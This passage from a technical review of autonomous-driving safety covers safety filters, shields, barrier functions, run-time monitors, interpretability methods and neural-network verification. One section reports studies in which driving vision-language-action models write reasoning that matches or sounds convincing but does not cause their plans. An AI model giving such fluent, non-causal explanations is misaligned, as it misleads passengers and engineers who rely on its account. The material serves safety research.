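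This filter permits an action only if a backup manoeuvre, full braking, will still be available afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three families of methods built on the same idea. Other manoeuvres can also serve as the backup, such as moving to the hard shoulder of a motorway, if the filter can establish that the shoulder is clear.

### Shields, barrier functions and traffic rules

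A shield is a filter that an algorithm builds from a formal rule and a model of the surroundings. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains linear temporal logic, a common language for such rules. The language adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so an engineer can write "always not in collision" or "always, if the light is red, do not enter the junction". An algorithm can convert the rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks whether the car is still obeying the rule.

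The engineer also supplies a finite-state model that includes everything other road users might do. The algorithm marks the states that break the rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. At run time, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state. In the braking case, the algorithm marks a state with a gap of 18 metres and a speed of 15 m/s because the car can no longer avoid the obstacle, even though it has not hit anything yet.

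The model has to be small enough for this search, and ten other cars already give far too many combinations. A shield for a busy junction therefore has to rely on a model that groups or ignores many details, and it cannot account for anything the model omits.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates probabilistic shields in small grid worlds, including one where the agent can slip into lava. The software computes the risk of each action in each state and blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept breaking the rule throughout training.

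A limit on the risk of each action does not hold the risk of a whole trip to the same level. If a car took an independent 0.1% risk of breaking the rule at each of ten decisions a second, it would have a 45% chance of breaking it within a minute. A second demonstration in the same work assumes the worst possible behaviour from an opponent and sets the permitted risk to zero.

Control barrier functions serve the same purpose when distance and speed vary continuously. The engineer defines a function *h* of the state that is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside it. An action *a* is permitted only if

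$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is already small. On the boundary *h* is zero, so the permitted actions cannot reduce it further. If some action meets the condition in every safe state, and the controller applies it continuously, the car never leaves the safe set.

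For the car and the obstacle, *h* can be the gap *g* minus the stopping distance:

$$h = g - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right)$$

with speed *v* and braking strength *b*. At a gap of 20.6 metres, *h* is 1.85. With α = 10 per second, the filter allows up to 1.4 m/s² of acceleration, close to the result of the step-by-step check. With α = 5 it requires the car to brake at 2.3 m/s² or more. With α = 1 it already requires some braking just under 34 metres from the obstacle. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter usually chooses the nearest permitted one, so its corrections can be gentle.

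Barrier functions can also be used during training. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes using them as run-time filters from using them as penalties in the reward or constraints on the policy update. A barrier penalty alone still permits violations, especially early in training and in unfamiliar conditions. If the barrier function *h* is a neural network, someone must also prove that it satisfies the barrier condition throughout the safe set.

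In driving, much depends on what the car ahead might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, answers this with explicit assumptions. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at speed $v_r$, may accelerate at *a* during its response time ρ, and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes no harder than $b_f$. With an obstacle for the front car ($v_f = 0$) and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the formula gives the 21.0 metres from the accelerating case. If both cars drive at 15 m/s, the response time is half a second, the front car can brake at 8 m/s², and the other figures stay the same, the gap has to be 16.5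 metres.

Further rules cover sideways distance, right of way and hidden road users. If the gap becomes too short, the car must respond in a prescribed way, usually by braking. The rules aim to ensure that the automated car never causes a collision, but another driver who breaks them can still run into it.

### Constraints and filters in the same traffic

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods in CARLA. A deep Q-network chose between high-level actions such as driving faster, driving slower and changing lanes. One comparison method trained the network with a Lagrangian constraint. Another checked the actions in order of Q-value, using formulas related to those above, and carried out the first that kept a safe distance.

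Yan and colleagues' full method uses 11 networks. If the check rejects the first network's choice, a network trained without that action chooses next, and this repeats until an action passes. The method also has a more careful rule for vehicles near the line between two lanes and a reward tied to safe distances.

| Test result | Plain network | Lagrangian | Action check | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
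| Collisions, two-lane road | 91.4% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions, merging | 2.7% | 42.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Collisions, exiting | 37.9% | 60.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Collisions, two-lane road with forced lane changes | 95.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 7.1% |
| Merges completed | 59.3% | 57.1% | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Exits completed | 0% | 0% | 42.3% | 80.2% |

The Lagrangian method almost eliminated collisions on the two-lane road, but the policy it trained collided far more often than the unconstrained network when merging and exiting. Poor tuning may be part of the reason, since this was one implementation. Still, the results show that a constraint in the training objective does not guarantee that the finished policy satisfies it.

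The action check worked almost perfectly until neighbouring cars began to cut in. In the forced-lane-change tests, where a nearby car could suddenly move into the policy's lane, the share of episodes without a collision fell from 100% to 38%. Checking the gap to the car ahead does not help if another vehicle appears inside that gap. Sometimes no safe action remains. When the gaps ahead and behind are both too short and the next lane is blocked, Yan and colleagues' rules permit only holding the current speed, which may end in a crash.

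One variant combined the action check with a better description of the traffic, which counts a car near the lane line as being in both lanes, and made some related changes. It cut the collision rate under forced lane changes from 62% to 12.5%. The filter could now respond while the other car was still crossing the line.

With the action check, the car almost never crashed but missed more than half of its exits. The full method took four exits in five, so many of the misses caused by filtering were avoidable. Its separate networks for the permitted actions probably helped, because each network had learned what to do when its preferred action was unavailable. But the reward and the check also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the networks.

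Filtering also made training safer. On the ordinary two-lane road, the plain network crashed in almost every training episode, and the Lagrangian version crashed in about one in ten. The action check prevented all training collisions there. However, a policy trained with the filter may depend on it, because the policy has never had to learn what happens without it. Removing the filter after training puts the policy in unfamiliar conditions, so the filter needs to stay in place.

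These tests were fairly easy in other respects. The policy's car drove at no more than 36 km/h, the surrounding traffic started at about 20 km/h, and the simulator gave the software every vehicle's exact position. Even with no collisions in 1,000 episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about three per 1,000 episodes.

### Predicting a violation

A run-time monitor watches for signs of danger and raises an alarm, leaving the response to another system. Such a monitor can work without a model of the traffic. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents one that observes only the Q-values of a trained policy.

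The monitor rounds the Q-values into groups so that it can treat similar situations alike. With groups 0.2 wide, Q-values of 3.05 and 3.15 fall into the same group. In a simulated highway task, this grouping reduced about 116,000 recorded states to 136. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then learns which combinations of groups tend to precede a collision. At each step, it estimates the probability that the current episode will end in a collision. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval exceeds 50%.

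In 1,000 highway test episodes, the policy had 59 collisions. The monitor predicted 40 of them and raised 46 false alarms. Its warnings came about three steps ahead on average, and sometimes only one. It did much better on two simple control problems, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, where it predicted all 231 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

The highway figures are less impressive than the overall scores of about 97% that Zolfagharian and colleagues report for the same task. Since 941 of the 1,000 episodes were safe, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right 94% of the time. With a safer policy, false alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms. If collisions occurred once in 10,000 episodes and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 720 would be genuine.

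Training the monitor also requires data from collisions. Its highway training data came from 4,000 episodes with 222 crashes, which a company could collect in a simulator but not on the road. Because the monitor's only input is the policy's Q-values, a sensor error that causes errors in the policy can cause errors in the monitor too.

Zolfagharian and colleagues did not test whether braking or any other response to the alarms would have prevented the crashes. Their method covers only Q-learning with a finite set of actions, so it would need changes for a policy that controls the brake pedal directly.

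### Models, perception and caution

The most common objection to filters is that they need an accurate model. In the braking case, suppose the road is slightly wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s². The filter still uses 6 m/s², so it lets the car hold its speed 20.6 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 21 km/h. Hu and colleagues criticise methods that combine barrier functions with a model of the system for this reason, and add that adequate models are hard to design for complex traffic.

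A safety filter can be easier to check than the policy because its model can be much simpler. To check a braking filter, an engineer needs to know the car's braking strength, its response time and the errors of its distance sensor, all of which a team can measure on a test track. The filter is a few lines of arithmetic. This argument is strong for obstacles and for cars that stay in their lane, but weaker for people, because no measurement gives an upper limit on how suddenly a human driver will change lanes. A filter that allowed for the worst case would rarely let the car drive beside a human driver.

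Perception errors are harder to handle. A filter can allow for an error of known size, as the one-metre correction did, and for delay. If the distance reading is 0.1 seconds old, the car at 15 m/s is 1.5 metres closer to the obstacle than the reading indicates. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in CARLA. It describes its work as the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

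No margin helps if the software fails to detect the van, because the filter then treats the road as empty and permits every action. Giving the filter a separate sensor, such as radar when the policy relies on cameras, can help because a single fault is then less likely to affect both. Fog or heavy rain could still affect both at once. The experiments by Yan and colleagues cannot show how large this problem is, since their software had no perception errors.

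A filter that allows for worse brakes, longer delays and larger sensor errors is more cautious, just as a policy trained on a wide range of brakes is. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the longer gap the filter leaves, and the car would keep slowing down to restore it. The most cautious response to the car ahead is also not always the safest, because sudden braking can cause a collision from behind.

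Better information, such as an estimate of the road's grip, can reduce this caution, and a filter that intervenes early can brake gently. Designers can also specify progress, for example by using temporal logic to combine "never collide" with "eventually reach the exit". *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns shields that preserve this second kind of requirement. But if the model allows other drivers to block the exit lane indefinitely, no shield can guarantee both requirements, and the designer has to decide what the car should do when it cannot exit safely.

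## Interpreting what a policy has learned

A safety filter can block a dangerous action without anyone knowing why the policy proposed it. Interpretability research looks for that reason by studying what a policy computes and which features its actions depend on. The argument that this makes cars safer, which Kuutti and colleagues made in 2019, has four steps:

1. Tests cover only a small sample of the situations a car will meet.
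2. A policy can pass those tests for the wrong reason.
3. Someone who knew the reason could predict where the policy would fail.
4. Interpretability therefore provides evidence that testing lacks.

Tests cover only a small sample of the situations a policy can face, since it can take millions of crash-free kilometres to establish a single collision rate. A policy can also do well for the wrong reason, as in causal confusion and goal misgeneralisation, although nobody knows how common this is in driving.

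An explanation of a policy's behavior can help engineers find failures if it is true and specific enough to suggest a test. Suppose a camera-based policy brakes for every broken-down van in its tests, but only because of the flashing hazard lights. If one van in 1,000 has a flat battery and no lights, 500 random approaches have a 61% chance of including no such van. An engineer who learns about the lights can switch them off in the simulator and see the failure on the first attempt. The explanation "the policy reacts to the van" is true but too vague to predict what the policy will do when the lights are off. A false explanation can do harm, because the engineer may stop looking.

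Interpretability mainly helps engineers decide what to test and how far a passed test applies to other situations, because they still have to run the policy to check a prediction about its behavior.

Some methods explain a single action, others describe the whole policy, and others identify computations inside the network. In their systematic review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier reviews of explainable driving software for not focusing on how the methods contribute to safety. The best count of how often researchers test their explanations comes from research on video games.

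### Heat maps for a single action

A saliency map colours an image according to how strongly each part affects the network's output. One common method works as follows:

1. Give the network an image and record its score for each action.
2. Blur a small patch of the image and record the scores again.
3. Colour the patch according to how much the scores changed.
4. Repeat for the rest of the image.

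Other versions mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the scores are to each pixel. If blurring the van lowers the score for braking but blurring the sky does not, this suggests that the policy brakes because of the van.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with additional experimental evidence.

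Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of this kind on agents they had trained to play Atari games. They used versions of the games that let them move objects or change the score. This is a better test than blurring, which creates images the game would never show, so the network's response to them may mean little.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency map's brightness around a tunnel through the bricks depended heavily on where the tunnel was on the screen. The map was bright there at first, but it dimmed when they shifted the bricks to the left and brightened when they shifted them to the right. This is evidence against the well-known explanation that trained agents aim at the tunnel, since the bright area should then follow the tunnel when it moves.

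The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the map, as if the agent were watching them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relation between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

The displayed score was also bright on the saliency map, even though a player does not need it to move through the maze. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as holding it constant or resetting it every few moments. The agent then played worse, often dying early, but the saliency map hardly changed.

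This last result partly supports saliency maps, because the experiment confirmed what the map had suggested, that the score mattered to the agent. But the map did not show how the agent used the score, or how much worse it would play when the score changed. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to explore hypotheses, not to explain behaviour. They studied only two games and one type of agent, but the same ambiguity would arise in a car, where a bright patch over the van could mean that the policy relies on the van's size, colour or hazard lights.

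### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the gap below 19 metres?", that ends in an action. If a tree behaves like the network, an engineer can study the tree instead. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for producing such trees. VIPER uses the DAgger procedure, with the trained network as the expert and a decision tree as the learner. The first tree learns from the network's actions in the states the network itself reaches. Each later tree also learns from the actions the network would choose in the states that previous trees reached. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

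VIPER adds a weight for each state *s*, which determines how often the state appears in the data for the next tree:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The weight is the difference between the return the network predicts from that state and the return it predicts after the worst action. In the van example, a car at 50 km/h and 17 metres from the van can still stop, but coasting for another tenth of a second makes a crash unavoidable. The worst action there lowers the predicted return by about 100 points. At 60 metres it makes almost no difference, because the car has time to correct it. The tree therefore learns to copy the network most accurately where a mistake would lower the return most.

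VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that played the video game Pong perfectly, as the original network did. Ordinary DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. A three-node tree kept a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot trained with PPO, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind an action, but a person cannot work through a deep tree. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance of size and performance. But trees also grow because each test compares one measurement with a fixed number. The car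 needs 16 metres to stop at 50 km/h and 23 metres at 60 km/h, so a tree has to approximate the relationship between speed and stopping distance with a separate rule for each range of speeds.

The tree can also have different faults from the network. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with only 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A mathematical check then showed that the tree's paddle could oscillate and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other mistakes in it. An engineer who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed this fault to the network, and could also have missed faults that the network did have.

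Engineers can avoid this problem by installing the tree itself as the policy. Everything they learn about the tree then applies to the system in use, and faults are easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues found the part of their Pong tree that chose a poor action and corrected it by adding a node at the top. However, their Pong trees took measurements such as the ball's position and speed as input, not images. In a car, perception software would have to supply such measurements, and engineers could not use the tree to explain that software's errors.

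### Policies that people can read from the start

A concept-based policy first converts the sensor data into named values, such as the gap ahead or the colour of a traffic light, and chooses its action from those values alone. An engineer can compare each value with the true one, or change it and see how the action responds. In the hazard-light example, the engineer could keep the gap at 19 metres, switch off the "lights flashing" value, and find the fault within minutes.

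Giving the policy a list of named concepts makes its input readable, but not necessarily its decision. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes recent work, much of which uses one network to find the objects in a game image and then trains an ordinary neural network to act on them. The designer also has to choose the concepts in advance. If they cover only upright vehicles, the policy's input may show an empty road where a van is lying on its side.

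A programmatic policy's decisions are also readable, because the policy is a short program. A program can calculate the stopping distance in one line and brake when the gap is smaller, whereas a decision tree needs many threshold rules to approximate the same boundary. Finding a good program is harder than training a network, because a small change to a program can completely change its behaviour. Some methods therefore need carefully designed building blocks, while others use a language model to explain a policy after training, and that explanation has to be tested separately.

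Researchers disagree about whether readable policies have to perform worse. Manganaris and colleagues suggest that the complexity that made learned robot policies useful also limits confidence in them. Kuznietsov and colleagues mention the opposing view that there may be no trade-off. The small examples support that view, since the Pong tree performed as well as its network. The running robot is weaker support, because its tree lost about 4% of the score and was still too large to read. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2018 that one method's programs did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole. Newer methods may have narrowed that gap.

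### Looking for a plan inside the network

A network's internal activations are the numbers that its layers pass to one another. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from them. A linear probe for an obstacle, for example, calculates

$$p(\text{obstacle}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

where *z* is the list of activations and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the probe works on new scenes, the activations contain information about the obstacle.

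The policy may still not use that information. A network that processes camera images may encode the van's colour even though colour has no effect on braking. To test whether the policy uses the information, researchers change the activations, for instance by adding a multiple of *w* so that the probe predicts an obstacle, and check whether the action changes as expected.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent was model-free, so nobody had given it a model of the game or a planning algorithm. Bush and colleagues trained probes for concepts that a planner would need, studied how plans formed in the agent's activations, and then altered those plans. Altering them changed the agent's behaviour, which is much stronger evidence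 that the agent uses the plans than a successful probe is. The plans also appeared in training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation before a move. The planning resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at once.

A similar method in a car might detect a planned lane change from the policy's activations a second before the car moved, giving other software time to check whether the lane was free. But Sokoban is played on a small grid with fixed rules, and a probe can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

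### Driving models that write out their reasoning

Some vision-language-action models write a sentence such as "slow down because a pedestrian is crossing" before they produce a path. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, describe this written reasoning as a guardrail that keeps a car's logic in line with traffic regulations. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that the text may instead be a rationalisation that is coherent but has no causal link to the driving decision.

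It is more important for a written explanation to be true than to reassure people. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria*, value interpretability because it builds public trust and helps engineers deal with errors. These aims can conflict, since a fluent but false explanation may increase trust while hiding an error. Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that explanations should instead match people's trust to what the car can do. A passenger cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it does this.

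A model's reasoning text can match its action without causing it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests four models for both matching and causation. To test causation, the researchers edited the model's own reasoning, for example by exchanging left and right, and let it plan again from the same images. They measured how far the path moved on average and subtracted the movement caused by rewording the text without changing its meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

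To test whether the text matches the action, they took the cases where the unedited reasoning announced a move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on. The table gives the path changes as a share of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

| Model | Text deleted | Most effective change of meaning | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
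| ORION | 7% | 4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

The ORION figures come from a different set of recorded drives.

AutoVLA's path usually matched its text, but putting a false decision in the text changed the path less than deleting the text did. The text and the path probably both depend on something else, such as the route instruction the model receives. A passenger would find the explanations convincing, and they would usually describe correctly what the car was about to do, but they would not be the reason for it.

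Changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text moved its path further, relative to blanking the cameras, than in any other model, so the text has some influence. But deleting the text moved the path hardly more than rewording it did. The model's own reasoning therefore seems to contribute little to its normal plan, although false reasoning can disturb it. Alpamayo-1.5 differs from Alpamayo-R1 mainly in having an additional stage of reinforcement learning, which did not bring the stated direction and the path closer together.

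Both Alpamayo models ended on the stated side in only about half of the cases, which is no better than chance. The measure may explain part of this result, because a bend in the road also moves the endpoint sideways. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that drives 60 metres along its lane ends up 3.6 metres to one side. If the model's text correctly describes a half-metre nudge in the other direction, the endpoint still appears to contradict it. In another set of drives, AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements concerned full turns, where this problem is smaller. The experiments with edited text do not depend on this measure.

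Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The models' new reasoning no longer treated the object as present, so the text does depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre from a nudge right to a nudge left, while the path stayed almost the same.

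### An obstacle that the network encoded and the plan ignored

Interpretability methods have helped diagnose one serious fault in a driving model, at least in simulation. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in the path of Alpamayo-1.5, and 58% of the model's plans would have driven the car into it.

The collisions had three possible causes. The network might not detect the obstacle, it might be unable to produce a braking path, or the obstacle might have too little influence on the path. Each would need a different fix, and counting collisions cannot show which one is responsible.

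To check whether the model detected obstacles, Cercola and colleagues created pairs of CARLA scenes that were identical except for the obstacle, and trained a linear probe on the model's visual activations. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the probe ranked them correctly 99.8% of the time. The activations therefore contained information about the obstacle, but the model still planned paths into the obstacle whenever it was 8 to 12 metres away. Most of the paths at 8 metres included hard braking, but it came too late.

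They then removed one input at a time in 120 recorded real drives. Removing the record of the car's recent motion shifted the planned position along the road roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the written reasoning had the smallest effect. In a separate simulated test, they turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned path became 0.4 metres longer. Turning the car also changed the image, so this test does not isolate the effect of the text, but it shows how far the plan can diverge from the text.

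In 273 recorded real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the length of the planned path depended on the car's speed and was unrelated to the object's distance. This result is less convincing than it looks, because most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, for which the car had no need to brake.

To find out whether the model could brake at all, Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged and corrected the path while the model was generating it. The model starts from random noise and turns it into a path *x* in small steps. At each step *k*, they added a push away from the obstacle:

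$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, v(x_k) - \eta_k \nabla E(x_k)$$

Here *v* is the network's own change to the path, and Δ*t* is the length of the step. *E* is a penalty that grows as the path runs past a safe stopping point, its gradient ∇*E* gives the direction of fastest increase, and η sets the strength of the push. When the push used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58% to 15%. In all the remaining collisions, the obstacle was 8 metres away, where the car sometimes had no room to stop. So the model could produce a braking path and had the information it needed, but the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

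The fault also appeared when the model could replan as it approached. In 24 simulated scenes based on real drives, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The uncorrected model slowed by about 2 m/s on average and hit the stopped car in 13 scenes, while the corrected model hit it in none.

Ordinary simulation would have revealed these collisions if it had included the right scenes, which are rare in recorded human driving because people seldom drive at speed towards a stationary obstacle in their lane. The probe and the interventions identified the cause. Without them, a developer might have spent months improving obstacle detection that already worked. This supports using interpretability to diagnose known failures, but not yet to predict unknown ones.

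The repair is not ready for use in a car. In the 24 scenes, the correction was always active and used the obstacle's exact position. A version that estimated the position from the model's own activations reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65% to 12% at new CARLA locations, but it failed in a second simulator with different graphics. Even after retraining in that simulator, it could not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one, so it might brake for ordinary traffic. All the obstacles were simulated, so the results do not show how often the model would fail on a real road.

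Other models may have a similar weakness. Cercola and colleagues tested Senna, which outputs driving decisions in words, and found that the decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without an obstacle, although the output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. The comparison cannot establish that the cause is the same.

None of these studies found a fault in a policy that was already driving on public roads. A correct diagnosis also doesn't show how many other faults the network has. Cercola and colleagues already knew that the car had hit the obstacle when they looked for it in the activations. Similarly, somebody would have to suspect that flashing lights affect braking before they could find the policy that brakes only for them.

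## Proving properties of a policy

Formal verification covers every input in a stated set, so it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. It may prove that the policy has a certain property throughout the set, find an input that breaks the property, or end without a verdict. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts the methods by whether the guarantee is absolute or probabilistic, and by whether it covers a single decision (step-wise) or a whole trajectory (multi-step). The step-wise tools are the most mature.

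### Writing down a property

A step-wise property consists of a set of inputs, *X*, and a set of unsafe outputs, *Y*. Suppose a simple policy reads the gap to the van and the car's speed, computes one score for "brake" and one for "go", and takes the action with the higher score. An engineer might require it to brake at every gap from 10 to 30 metres and every speed from 60 to 80 km/h. *X* then contains every combination of gap and speed in those ranges, and *Y* contains every pair of scores in which "go" is at least as high as "brake".

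The policy *f* has the property if none of the outputs it can produce from *X* lies in *Y*:

$$f(X) \cap Y = \varnothing$$

A single input whose output lies in *Y* disproves the property, and the engineer can replay that case in a simulator. Because *f*(*X*) is hard to compute exactly, many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain it. If this set does not overlap *Y*, the property holds. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the policy may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

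The same form covers sensor noise. If a radar reading can be wrong by one metre, *X* contains every gap within a metre of the reading, and the property is that no such error changes the policy's output from "brake" to "go". Engineers can write these sets in a standard language, VNN-LIB, and give the same file to different verifiers. The proof covers only the inputs they specified, so a proof that the policy brakes correctly at speeds up to 80 km/h doesn't guarantee that it will at 81 km/h.

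### Computing bounds

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the calculation works. Let *g* be the gap in hundreds of metres and *v* the speed in hundreds of km/h, so that *g* lies in [0.1, 0.3] and *v* in [0.6, 0.8]. The two scores are

$$\text{brake} = \text{ReLU}(v - g), \qquad \text{go} = \text{ReLU}(v - 0.5) + 0.05$$

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

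Interval bound propagation carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network. The difference *v* − *g* lies between 0.6 − 0.3 and 0.8 − 0.1, so the brake score is at least 0.3. The difference *v* − 0.5 is at most 0.3, so the go score is at most 0.35. Since 0.3 is less than 0.35, these bounds neither prove nor disprove that the brake score is always higher. They compare scores from two different situations, since the lowest brake score occurs at 60 km/h and the highest go score at 80 km/h.

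Splitting the speed range at *v* = 0.7 solves the problem:

| Speed *v* | Lowest brake score | Highest go score | Brake exceeds go by at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The policy therefore brakes for all of the infinitely many combinations in *X*. Branch and bound automates this procedure. It computes bounds, sets aside the parts of *X* where they prove the property, splits the remaining parts, and repeats until it has proved the property for all of *X* or found a counterexample.

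Linear relaxation needs less splitting because it carries formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Both ReLUs in the example receive only positive numbers, so they change nothing, and the brake score minus the go score is

$$(v - g) - (v - 0.5 + 0.05) = 0.45 - g$$

The speed cancels out. Since *g* is at most 0.3, braking wins by at least 0.15, and no split is necessary.

The method becomes inexact when a ReLU's input can be either negative or positive, because that range includes the bend in the ReLU's graph. The verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(*z* + 1). At *z* = 0, this line gives 0.75, but the ReLU's true output is 0. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. A verifier can remove the error at one ReLU by treating negative and positive *z* as separate cases, since the ReLU is a straight line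 in each. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with this kind of splitting and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds.

### Exact solvers and the limits of computation

An exact solver makes no such approximation. It considers both cases for every ReLU, often by translating the network into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For *y* = ReLU(*z*), the constraints are

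$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le z + Md, \quad y \le M(1-d), \quad d \in \{0, 1\}$$

where *M* is larger than any value the neuron can reach. If *d* = 0, the constraints force *y* to equal *z*, and if *d* = 1, they force it to equal zero. The solver then searches for an input in *X* that gives an output in *Y*. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search the same cases with a combination of logic and arithmetic. Marzari and colleagues recommend solvers of this type for debugging, because they return a concrete failure.

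Fifty neurons that could each be active or inactive give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Solvers rule out most of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because the problem is NP-hard. It is NP-hard because ReLUs can compute logical operations. If *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*) equals 1 when at least one of them is. A network can therefore represent a long logical formula, and checking whether its output can reach 1 is equivalent to checking whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method for that problem exists.

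NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a given policy may be much easier to verify. If *X* is small, most neurons stay on one side of zero, so they need no split.

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its large table of manoeuvres into small neural networks, which have been a benchmark for verifiers ever since, including in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The benchmark may be too easy to reveal differences between verifiers. In the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, many verifiers performed similarly on one ACAS Xu property, but their running times diverged on policies trained by reinforcement learning, where methods based on bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

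### Safe decisions that lead to a crash

Suppose an engineer has proved that a car brakes fully whenever the gap to an obstacle is under 20 metres. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car needs 25²/(2 × 6), or about 52 metres, to stop if it decelerates at 6 m/s². If it starts braking only at 20 metres, it satisfies the proved property but hits the obstacle at about 71 km/h.

The proof is correct, but it does not cover how the car reached a gap of 20 metres at that speed. To rule out a crash, the engineer also has to show that the car never reaches that gap at more than about 14.9 m/s (54 km/h), the limit for a car that makes ten decisions a second. Checking single decisions cannot establish this, because it depends on a sequence of decisions and on how the car moves between them.

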